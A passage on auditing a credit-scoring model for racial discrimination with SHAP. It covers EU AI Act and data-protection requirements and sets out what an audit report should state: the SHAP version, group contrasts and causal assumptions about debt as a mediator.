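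The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies credit scoring as high-risk. It calls for providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but doesn't prescribe SHAP or a division into direct and indirect effects. This is less specific than Rajamanickam suggests in saying that the Act requires documentation of "discriminatory impact mechanisms". The Act also provides a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision.

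EU data protection law gives people a separate right to information about automated decisions. In a 2025 case about a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU Court of Justice held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation. It suggested that a company could tell the person how different personal data would have changed the result. SHAP scores don't provide this because they compare the person with an average.

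### What an audit should report

The report needs to state which version of SHAP produced the scores. For the refitted loan model, the group contrast for race is zero with marginal SHAP, 4.3 points with conditional SHAP and 8.7 points if race comes first. A reader who sees only one of these numbers can't tell whether it measures the model's use of race or the association between race and debt.

A usable report on this model would include at least the following:

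| Item | Entry for the refitted loan model |
|---|---|
| Output explained | Predicted probability of refusal, in percentage points |
| Inputs | Debt only; the auditor has race data for comparing groups |
| SHAP version | Marginal, with all applicants as background data |
| Summary of scores | Signed group contrasts: 0 for race, 8.7 for debt |
| Comparison model | A model trained with race and averaged over it has a gap of 8 points |
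| Causal graph | Race affects debt, with no common cause; the data can't confirm this |
| Status of debt | Resolving variable, or disputed, with reasons |

The causal graph should include variables that the auditor knows about but couldn't measure, such as savings. If the auditor isn't sure whether race affects debt or a common cause affects both, the report should describe the 8.7 points as a difference associated with debt, not as an indirect effect of race.

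The report should record the status of each mediator separately, because a lender may have a good case for using debt and a poor one for using zip code. It should also state who judged that status and on what evidence, such as repayment data or a comparison with less discriminatory models. If debt is a resolving variable, the auditor's remaining objection to the refitted model concerns only the 0.7 points that arise because debt is a clue to race. If it is not, the objection concerns all 8.7 points. When the status of debt is disputed, the report should give both figures.
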